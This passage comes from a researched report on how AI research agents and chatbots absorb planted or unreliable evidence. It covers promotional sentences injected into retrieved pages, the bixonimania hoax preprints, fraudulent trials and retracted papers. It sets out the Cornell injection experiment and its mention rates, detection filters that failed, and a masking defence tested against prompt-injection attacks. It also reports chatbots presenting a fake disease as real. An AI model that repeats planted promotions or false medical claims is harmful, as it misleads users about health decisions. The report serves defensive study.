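OpenAI's products therefore seem much less exposed than Google's, at least in the versions these studies tested. But the figures cover only citations, so a low share doesn't prove that a model never read the comments. The grading is also approximate. Mochizuki and Noguchi put all government and academic publishers in the hardest grade, which would have been wrong for the CDC's hijacked subdomains. They put news media in the middle, although Vísir prints articles by its readers.

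### What one altered page did to the reports

The Cornell team then tested the effect of adding promotional text to a recurring page, which they simulated without changing the live web. For each system and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in a search, their software added a sentence of about 13 words to the excerpt before passing it to the agent. The sentence promoted something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin.

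They measured three things:

- **Exposure** is the share of runs in which the search returned the chosen page and the agent received the altered text.
- **Citation** is the share of reports that cited the altered page.
- **Mention** is the share of reports that named the fictional product or business.

No report named the fictional item unless the agent had received the altered text. The overall mention rate is therefore the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. Writing E for exposure and M for mention, the calculation for Co-STORM is:

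P(M) = P(E) × P(M given E) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the fictional item in 50.6% of those, or about 30.7% of all its reports.

| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention given exposure | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

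The paper's abstract says 38% to 51% of reports cited the altered text, but in the detailed results this is the share that mentioned the fictional item among runs where the system received that text. Over all runs, the share was 22% to 37%, which is still a lot for one sentence on one page. STORM had the highest overall rate because it runs more searches and found the page more often, although Co-STORM was slightly more likely to repeat the text once it had received it.

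Search excerpts are short, so an added sentence makes up a large part of one. The team therefore ran another version in which the agents received whole Reddit threads, with altered text on three pages per topic. The added text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved, yet the mention rate among exposed runs was still 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. None of the three systems screens the contents of the pages it retrieves. An agent built in the same way would presumably be just as vulnerable to a reader's comment below an article on a listed site.

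The subject also mattered. In the test with excerpts, 45% to 100% of exposed reports mentioned a fictional roadside-assistance company, depending on the system, but at most 30% mentioned a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency, which is plausible but untested.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the models that people use now. The team did not attack the commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They also didn't test whether moderators would remove such a post or whether it would appear in search results. The figures are best read as showing how a fairly weak model handles false text that moderators have left up and a search engine has returned.

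### Supplements, and what is happening on Reddit

In the main experiment, supplements looked like a fairly safe topic because the agents hardly ever retrieved the altered pages. After releasing a first draft, the team ran a second simulation with 460 questions adapted from Reddit communities about supplements and similar substances. They kept only questions about substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. This time the added text praised a compound that doesn't exist.

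Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10% of the total). The software only looked for the name, so a mention is not necessarily a recommendation. In one sample report, the agent wrote only that some users had switched to the compound. The questions also came from Reddit, which probably made Reddit pages more likely to turn up. Even so, one in ten is a worrying rate for people who are deciding whether to take a poorly studied drug. Their questions fall into a data void, much like the ones that led chatbots to cite the Pravda network.

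Companies already seem to be trying this. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were posting there to influence the answers of AI search engines. This is good evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

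Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that company executives and outside studies place Reddit among the sources chatbots cite most. Reddit now uses its own AI to combat AI-generated marketing. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported that the new tools had cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day. About four-fifths of the exposure remains, and the figure covers all spam, not just posts aimed at chatbots.

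### Does blocking these sites make reports worse?

The obvious remedy is to leave out sites that the public can write to, which an allowlist does unless its author adds them. To test how this would affect the reports, the Cornell team ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without the eight platforms. Blocking them reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and the system didn't run extra searches to replace the lost pages. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

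The paper nevertheless concludes that blocking degrades the reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grades mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and that their measure of source variety doesn't fully capture what first-hand accounts contribute. These are reasonable criticisms of the measurements, but they leave the conclusion with very little support. The grade fell by less than 1%, and the team didn't check whether the reports became less accurate or less useful to the people asking.

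How much an allowlist loses by excluding such platforms probably depends on the question. Other customers may well be the best source on how to get out of an internet contract, but a Reddit thread adds little to a regulator's label on the dose of a drug. On this evidence, a medical allowlist loses very little by excluding them. A system that reads fewer pages might lose more, but the team didn't run the blocking test on OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question.

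Blocking whole platforms doesn't help with comments or contributed articles on the sites that remain, so the team also looked for ways to detect planted text. One common filter measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a passage. It catches the garbled text that some automated attacks produce. The team tested three methods of this kind on 300 altered excerpts and 300 genuine ones of similar length. The best scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text was also more fluent than what real users write, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded genuine comments and kept the advertising.

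Checking the finished reports didn't work either. Altered reports closely resembled the clean reports on the same questions. They were also more similar to them than clean reports on the same topic were to one another, but this isn't very informative, because those clean reports answered different questions and would naturally differ more. Altered reports are still hard for a user to detect, since one added recommendation barely changes a long report and the user has no clean copy to compare it with.

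The team did not measure how well a capable language model would judge each excerpt. They only calculated how many more calls to the model this would require, which was 7% to 11% if it screened only user-generated pages and 33% to 61% if it screened everything. That increase seems acceptable for medical questions, so it is unfortunate that nobody knows whether the screening would work.

### Hiding the parts of a page that outsiders wrote

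Another approach is to allow the page but hide the parts its owner can't vouch for. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues built a system that does this (*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, 2026). The site's owner labels the regions that hold comments, reviews or other outside material, and software replaces each one with a placeholder before the agent sees the page.

If the agent needs something from a hidden region, it asks a second model a question. That model reads the text and can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. For example, the agent could ask whether a review mentions nausea and get the answer "yes" without reading the review. When a task needs wording from a hidden region, such as a person's name, the user has to approve the text first.

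Masking is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes instructions in a page's text for its user's. The team tested it on a simulated copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site, using Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 different attacks. About 17% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, 8% when the prompt warned the agent about them, and none with masking. When the team mislabelled one crucial region as trusted, the rate with masking rose to 6%. On ten purpose-built websites, agents with masking completed their tasks about as often as agents without it, but cost 5% to 84% more.

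The system gives less protection against false evidence than against hijacking. If a comment falsely claims that a drug cured someone, the second model may accurately report that the comment describes a cure, and the agent then has a false fact in an acceptable format. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can corrupt answers this way. The risk is smaller when an agent combines many reviews, because the second model reads each one separately and an attacker would have to control a large share of them. An agent looking for medical evidence could also leave the hidden regions unread, so that masking works like an allowlist for parts of a page.

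This would suit a news article with comments underneath. It would do little for Wikipedia or a Reddit thread, where outsiders wrote nearly everything and masking their text would leave the agent with almost nothing to read. It also depends on an honest site owner, so the team suggests using it with a list of trusted domains. An attacker who hijacked a subdomain would decide what to label there.

Few websites label their pages for this purpose, so the team tested whether a model could work out the labels. To protect the model from planted instructions, they showed it only the page's structure, with all the text removed. It scored 0.997 on Reddit, 0.88 on Booking.com and 0.84 on GitLab, where 1 means perfect agreement with handwritten labels. These are good results for comments and reviews, which tend to sit in recognisable parts of a page. Contributed opinion pieces like those Vísir publishes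 would be harder to label, because they can have exactly the same layout as news reports.

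## Preprints on listed scholarly sites

Researchers post preprints on dedicated servers, and many of these papers then reach indexes and archives that belong on almost any medical allowlist. A preprint is harder to tell from peer-reviewed work than a reader's comment is, because it looks like a journal article and its author is usually a real researcher.

### What preprint servers check

Preprint servers screen what they post. bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, check for plagiarism, non-scientific material and claims that could endanger public health. medRxiv also asks authors about ethics approval and trial registration. At arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields, volunteer moderators mainly check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category.

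Screeners don't normally verify that the data exist or that the analysis is right. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, noted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth checks and now relies more on outside peer review to filter computer science review articles and position papers.

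### Reviewed and unreviewed papers at one address

OpenAI's sample list for semaglutide includes PubMed. In 2020, the US National Institutes of Health began adding preprints of research it funds to PubMed and to PubMed Central, its free archive of full papers. Europe PMC, a similar service based in Britain, has indexed preprints since 2018. A rule that allows any of these domains therefore admits preprints as well as reviewed papers.

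Some journal publishers also run preprint servers. The open-access publisher MDPI runs Preprints.org, Springer Nature owns Research Square, and Elsevier owns SSRN. These servers have their own domains, so a developer can leave them off a list of domains, but someone who approves sources by publisher may let them in without noticing. JMIR Publications, which specialises in digital health, keeps its preprints on a subdomain of jmir.org, so an entry for its journals normally covers the preprints as well. F1000Research posts articles before inviting reviewers and keeps reviewed and unreviewed articles on one site, so no domain rule could separate them.

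### Where the label is, and how an agent loses it

The records for these papers show which ones are preprints. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers called DOIs, gives a preprint the type "posted-content" and the subtype "preprint", and can link it to the journal version. PubMed puts "[Preprint]" in the citation. Software can look up these fields, but an agent that reads only its search results may not see them.

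*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man who became manic during intense use of ChatGPT. The paper is a preprint on Preprints.org, and its web page has hidden tags that give search engines the title, author, date and other details. None of the citation tags states that the paper is unreviewed. Their only hints are the publisher's name, "Preprints", and the same word in the DOI. A search engine may take its excerpt from the description tag, which contains an abstract with the usual headings of a medical case report. An agent that saw only this excerpt would have little reason to suspect that the paper was unreviewed.

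Preprints.org adds a cover page to its PDFs with the words "Not peer-reviewed version" above the title, as on *On the Thorny Issue of Single-Submission* (Izunobi, 2024). But many retrieval systems cut a long document into passages and give the model only those that best match the question, so a passage from the paper's results section would not include the notice.

A label in the title is much more likely to appear in search results, since search tools nearly always return titles. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), bioRxiv and medRxiv have put "Withdrawn:" at the start of withdrawn preprints' titles in the metadata since August 2023, partly for people who find the paper in outside search results. They also replace the main page with a notice and watermark the PDFs of earlier versions. Servers could label every preprint's title in the same way, which would be an easy fix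 for much of the problem.

### The invention of bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of screens. She was teaching students how language models are built, and told Scientific American that she wanted a case they could follow through the system (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). She put "mania", a psychiatric term, in the name so that doctors would realise the eye condition was fake.

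The first of two blog posts went up on Medium in March 2024. Two preprints followed, credited to the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and several co-authors who were also fictional.

Both preprints were on Preprints.org, as their DOIs and the server's own pages confirm, but some reports describe the location differently. The newsletter AI Central's *Bixonimania* names SciProfiles, an academic social network, and Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* mentions "a couple of servers". The confusion probably arose because MDPI owns both sites and Preprints.org links to SciProfiles.

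The first preprint was *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024). According to its record, the server received the paper on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), took only two days, from 4 to 6 May, although its subtitle described a trial "with an r-BS design".

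Anyone who read the whole first paper would have seen that it was fake. The results section calls its accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and the conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The paper credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. One reference ends with "Fictional Reference".

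An agent that read only the abstract would have missed every planted warning. The abstract describes a rare disorder that affects about one person in 90,000 and a model that detects it with 92% accuracy. A physicist might have noticed an error, though, because the abstract gives the wavelength of "blue light" as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

### What the chatbots and the reviewers did

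By the time Chris Stokel-Walker reported the story in *Nature* on 7 April 2026, four AI products had presented bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. The AI search engine Perplexity repeated the figure of one in 90,000. Some of the questions named bixonimania, while others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

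When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms of bixonimania without naming it, the chatbot first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned screens. A viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease was wrong. According to AI Central, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

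A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that presented the disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the Springer Nature journal *Cureus* in November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. They found that patients with more severe discolouration spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and cited one of the fake preprints.

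Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, but she hasn't published a before-and-after comparison. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication, after *Nature* had contacted the journal. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, three days after the *Nature* report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first. According to Upworthy, Osmanovic Thunström had decided to retract both and keep copies where language models wouldn't pick them up. Several chatbots corrected their answers after the publicity, but she had screenshots of Copilot and Gemini still describing bixonimania as a recently proposed condition.

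### What the case proves

The case is good evidence that screening at Preprints.org was weak, since a paper that declared itself fictional got through twice. It is much weaker evidence about how preprints affect AI answers, because the blog posts made the same claim. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the systems picked up both the blogs and the preprints, and that she hadn't expected them to pick up either.

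The dates make the blogs a plausible source of the chatbots' answers. When Copilot gave its answer in April 2024, the first blog post had been online for weeks, but the first preprint appeared only on the 26th. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 matches the preprint's abstract, but the first blog post was called "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and may also have contained the figure. A better test would have put one invented disease only on a blog and another only on a preprint server.

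The speed also suggests that Copilot found the claim by searching the web, since developers usually take months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström set out to show how false claims enter training data, but if Copilot did search the web, an allowlist might have kept this claim out.

None of the chatbots used an allowlist. A hard filter would almost certainly have blocked Medium, and few hospitals would list Preprints.org. An agent would more likely have found the preprints through an index. Preprints.org advertises on its cover pages that its preprints appear in Europe PMC, Google Scholar and Web of Science, so an agent restricted to Europe PMC could have found them even if nobody had approved Preprints.org itself.

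Even a fully enforced ban on preprints would not have excluded the *Cureus* paper, which was peer-reviewed, described real patients, and was available on PubMed Central at a US government address. Until the retraction, an agent that followed every rule in a strict medical allowlist could have told a user that bixonimania was an emerging condition and cited a peer-reviewed source for it.

### A preprint that changed pooled results

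Bixonimania was a harmless condition that nobody had. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square about ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. They reported 2 deaths among 200 patients given ivermectin and 24 among 200 given standard care. The relative risk, which is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, was therefore

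(2/200) ÷ (24/200) ≈ 0.08,

or about 92% fewer deaths. Hardly any drug for a severe infection works that well.

Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found plagiarised passages in the paper and looked into its data. The *Guardian* reported in July 2021 that the records included patients who had died before the trial's stated start date, and that the data analyst Nick Brown had counted at least 79 records that looked like copies of others. Research Square withdrew the preprint that month, after readers had viewed it more than 150,000 times.

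Reviewers had also pooled Elgazzar's trial with other ivermectin trials. A meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with more precise estimates, and most of the others were small and recorded few deaths, so one dramatic result could change the average a lot. Bryant and colleagues combined 15 trials with 2,438 patients in the *American Journal of Therapeutics* and estimated a relative risk of death of 0.38, or 62% fewer deaths. When they left out Elgazzar's trial, the relative risk rose to 0.51, or 49% fewer deaths.

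Hill and colleagues withdrew their own meta-analysis, which had found 56% fewer deaths, and published a revised one. They concluded that the significant effect depended on trials that were at high risk of bias or possibly fraudulent, so the preprint alone didn't create the apparent benefit. Without those trials, the relative risk was 0.90, with uncertainty ranging from a large benefit to considerable harm. Large trials later found no useful effect.

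Both meta-analyses appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so an agent that avoided preprints would still have read their inflated estimates, with the added assurance that reviewers had approved them.

### More papers, and a cap on them

Preprint servers now have far more submissions to screen. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five submissions.

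On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Moderators used to intervene when someone submitted far more than one person could plausibly write, but AI tools have made it hard to tell how much that is. Boboris presents the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI heavily.

The cap slows down individual submitters but involves no check on the papers themselves. It applies only to the submitter, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects that large collaborations can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, roughly 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, and one month is too short to judge the cap, but there was no sign of a fall.

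arXiv has also begun to punish carelessness. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a one-year suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist or the model's own notes about filling in real numbers later. There is plenty to find. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* (2026) cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 made-up references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson welcomed the suspensions but doubted that they would work on that scale.

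It is easy to check whether a reference exists, but a paper with false patient records and genuine references would pass that check, as Elgazzar's paper might have done. More submissions also leave moderators with less time for each one, so a paper's presence on a server probably gives an agent weaker evidence of its quality than it did two years ago.

### What a list loses without preprints

Excluding preprints altogether would deprive an agent of some of the best recent evidence. In June 2020, researchers on the British RECOVERY trial posted a preprint showing that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results more than three weeks later, and an agent that waited for the journal would have withheld a sound, life-saving result in the meantime.

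Most preprints that reach a journal also change little before publication. Brierley and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2022) compared preprints posted on bioRxiv and medRxiv early in the pandemic with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, and most of these changes didn't alter the substance. Janda and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2022) compared 547 clinical studies posted on medRxiv with their journal versions. The main numerical results matched in 81% of the pairs that reported them, and the interpretation matched in 96%.

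These figures somewhat overstate how reliable preprints are, because the comparison excludes papers that never reach a journal. Janda and colleagues found that 77% of the medRxiv preprints in their sample month had been published about two years later. If every unpublished preprint were worthless, and the 96% held for the rest, about 74% of all preprints would have kept their interpretation (0.77 × 0.96). That estimate is too pessimistic, since authors leave sound work unpublished for many reasons. Agreement with the journal version shows only that a paper's interpretation didn't change during review and editing, not that it is right.

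Whether an allowlist should admit preprints depends on what the agent is for. In computer science, where many researchers read new work on arXiv long before it appears anywhere else, excluding preprints would leave an agent badly out of date. Excluding them matters much less when a patient asks about a dose, because an unreviewed trial should rarely change a dose. For a question about what researchers are testing now, a preprint is often the best source available, provided the agent checks its status and tells the user it is unreviewed.

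## Retracted papers and the reviews and guidelines built on them

A retracted paper, unlike a preprint, has normally passed peer review, but an allowlist works no better for it. Oppenlaender (2026) explains in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that publishers typically keep a retracted article on their site and attach a notice giving the reason. They usually also change the title and add a watermark to the PDF. A hard filter that admitted the article when it was published will therefore still admit it after the retraction.

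Journals have other ways to correct the record. A correction fixes a minor error that doesn't invalidate the findings. An expression of concern warns that a paper may have a serious problem, often during an investigation. Removal, the harshest measure, takes the article off the publisher's site, though copies may remain elsewhere.

### How long a bad trial stays in good standing

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of granisetron, a drug that prevents nausea after surgery. In 2000 a group of German doctors wrote to a journal that his data were "incredibly nice", because side effects were suspiciously similar in different groups of patients. A 2006 Cochrane review of anti-nausea drugs still pooled his trials with other researchers'. John Carlisle, the review's lead author, later analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and showed in 2012 that chance could hardly have produced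 their data. Journals began to retract the trials in bulk only after that. By September 2023 Fujii had 172 retractions, the second-highest total for any author, according to *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* (Er-Reguyeg, Boudry and Mouriaux, 2024).

Most retractions come sooner than that. The VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025), traced 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted by November 2024. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months (interquartile range 12.1 to 89.8 months). An agent that looked up one of these trials a year after publication would have found no retraction about three times out of four.

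The true delays are probably longer, since the study could count only trials that journals had already retracted, and some flawed trials from 2020 presumably haven't been retracted yet. Journals also take time to act on complaints. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of 22.1 months from the submission of a concern to the journal's first correction. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported that a *BMJ* Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns.

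The longer a paper stands before it is retracted, the more chances reviewers have to use it. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of retracted pharmacy papers. Papers cited in systematic reviews had stood for about 7 years before retraction, compared with 3.2 years for the others. A status check may therefore be slowest to catch the papers that do the most damage.

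### How many papers journals retract

The Retraction Watch Database held over 68,000 retractions in mid-November 2026, by Retraction Watch's own count. The number of papers that are currently retracted may be a little lower because, as Bradford notes in *Rising Retraction Rates*, some entries are expressions of concern, corrections or papers that a journal has since reinstated.

This is a small number compared with everything that journals publish. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) counted nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024 in journals covered by Web of Science, a large index of research. Journals had retracted over 49,000 of them, or 11.82 per 10,000. The rate in clinical and life sciences was 14.65 per 10,000, or about one paper in 680.

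An agent that read one medical paper at random would therefore seldom have a problem, but a review pools many papers. If retractions were spread evenly, the chance that a review of 20 medical papers included at least one retracted paper would be

1 − (1 − 0.001465)²⁰ ≈ 0.029,

or about 3%. In practice they are not spread evenly. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), which examines AI systems that carry out research, describes retracted papers as concentrated in contested or fraud-prone subjects. The risk for a question on such a subject could be much higher than the average suggests.

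Retraction rates also differ greatly between publishers. Oppenlaender found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320.02 at Hindawi, about 80 times the rate. Most of Hindawi's retractions came around 2023, when its owner, Wiley, retracted 11,000 Hindawi papers, as Retraction Watch told a US congressional hearing in April 2026.

These rates are unreliable as quality scores for choosing which publishers to allowlist, because a low rate may mean that a publisher has few bad papers or that it rarely retracts them. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that the growth in retractions is like cancer screening, in that more people are now looking for misconduct and so finding more of it. Retraction Watch testified to Congress that retractions "still take too long" and that there should be more of them.

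Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter, is less concerned. He told Bradford that scientists move on from bad studies, and that an editorial note of concern would do as well as a retraction. This may be true of specialists, who often know which results in their field nobody trusts. But an agent has little access to this informal knowledge and depends on what is in the paper's record.

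### Labels that go missing

In July and August 2023, Er-Reguyeg and colleagues checked how different websites labelled 151 retracted papers on eye diseases. The publishers' own sites labelled fewer than 90% of the article records and fewer than 80% of the full texts as retracted. About 80% of the full texts found through Unpaywall and Open Access Button, two services that find free copies of papers, were labelled. The research databases Dimensions and Scite labelled 97.3% and 95.8% of the records they held for these papers.

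The team sampled from PubMed's own list of retracted papers, so the study can't show how many retractions PubMed misses. It also covers only one small field, as it stood three years ago. But a publisher's site is about as good a source as an allowlist can include, and an agent that opened one of these papers there would have had roughly a one in five chance of reading it without a warning.

Publishers had marked the retraction in the titles of only 74 of the 151 papers. Google Scholar and Web of Science were more likely to label those 74 as retracted, which suggests that a label in the title spreads to other sites. The title label didn't noticeably deter researchers from citing the papers, though, since papers with and without it both had a median of one citation in the period starting a year after retraction.

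Watermarks are no more consistent. Bakker and colleagues cite a study in which only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark. Software that extracts text from a PDF can also lose the watermark. An agent is also unlikely to learn of a retraction from later papers. According to another study they cite, over 94% of the citations that biomedical papers receive after retraction don't mention the retraction.

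### What AI tools did with retracted papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, May 2026) tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three AI products for researchers between June and September 2025. The 15 retracted papers used in the test were the ten most cited on Retraction Watch's list and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

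For each paper, the team asked five questions. In the first two, they asked for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles, without naming the paper. In the third, they gave the paper's title and authors and asked for a summary. In the last two, they asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why. Two researchers marked each answer right or wrong. They marked an answer wrong if it mentioned the paper without a warning or merely called it "controversial".

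| Tool and version | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |

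The research tools did worst, although they draw on scholarly literature and are in that respect the closest of the nine to an agent with an allowlist. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools rely on fixed databases that aren't regularly updated from sources such as PubMed. The study assessed only the answers, so it doesn't show whether a tool had no record of the retraction or had one and didn't use it. The team separately tested OpenEvidence, which covers only healthcare and had data for only some of the papers. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying papers as retracted.

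The low numbers in the last column are less encouraging than they look. A tool that left a retracted paper out of its overview may have detected the retraction, or it may not have found the paper. The standard was also strict in places. One of the 15 papers was a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 because of problems with how the researchers assigned people to diets. The journal published a corrected version at the same time, with broadly similar results, so a tool that repeated the main finding without a warning would have lost the point for that paper but not misled anyone very badly.

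With only 15 papers, the ranking of the general chatbots means little. Repeating a question changed the rating for about 3% of ChatGPT 4's questions and 25% of Consensus's, so a user who checked a paper twice could get two different verdicts.

In a 2025 study, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had drawn other serious concerns. They didn't ask directly about retraction, which would have made the test easier by telling the model what to look for. They submitted each paper 30 times. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern, and some papers got high marks for quality. *Dead Science Walking* identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o-mini and cites a separate 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o,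 DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

Thelwall's first study left open whether the model didn't know about the retractions or knew and failed to mention them. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models directly whether papers had been retracted. Anyone can download these models, and they were run without web access. The test used 161 of the papers, all retracted before October 2023 and widely discussed online, so the models had ample opportunity to learn of the retractions in training. Given the title and abstract, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). The models often gave wrong explanations even when they correctly identified a paper as retracted.

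The models also judged 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted, and from titles and abstracts they wrongly flagged a paper as retracted in 28 of about 49,000 usable answers. Because retracted papers are also rare, even this low error rate matters. If the models checked 100,000 ordinary papers, about 118 would be retracted at the overall rate given earlier. On average, each of the three models would correctly flag about 18 of those and wrongly flag about 57 others. Roughly three in four flags would therefore be false, even if the models identified obscure retractions as reliably as famous ones.

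The models were much better at recognizing a retracted paper from a label than from its contents. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models read the full text, they got eight of nine answers right. But when Thelwall asked whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors", the models answered yes for most papers in every journal, and Gemma did so for nearly all of them. A model that finds clear errors in almost every paper can't use them to identify the ones a journal should retract.

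An author's reputation may also mislead models. Retraction Watch reported that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list had 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with more retractions than anybody else, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The 18% error rate is hundreds of times higher than the one in Thelwall's test, where the models saw no authors' names and the papers had no connection with a notorious author. Some of the chatbots may have flagged valid papers because they carried Boldt's name.

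All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Thelwall's three couldn't look anything up, and he states that his 2026 result doesn't apply to versions that can search the web. A current agent with search could do far better, because it can query a retraction database in seconds instead of relying on what the model remembers. But it may not make that query without being asked. ChatGPT didn't mention retractions in any of 6,510 reports, which is a reason to test whether an agent checks for them before relying on it to do so.

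### Retracted trials inside reviews that still stand

An agent that checked every paper it cited for retraction could still pass on the results of a retracted trial, because a review that pooled the trial normally has no retraction notice of its own. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues searched more than 82,000 citations of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from 312 of the trials. They excluded reviews that had themselves been retracted, so all 847 would have passed a retraction check.

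The team then recalculated the reviews' meta-analyses. In its simplest form, a meta-analysis computes a weighted average,

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ,

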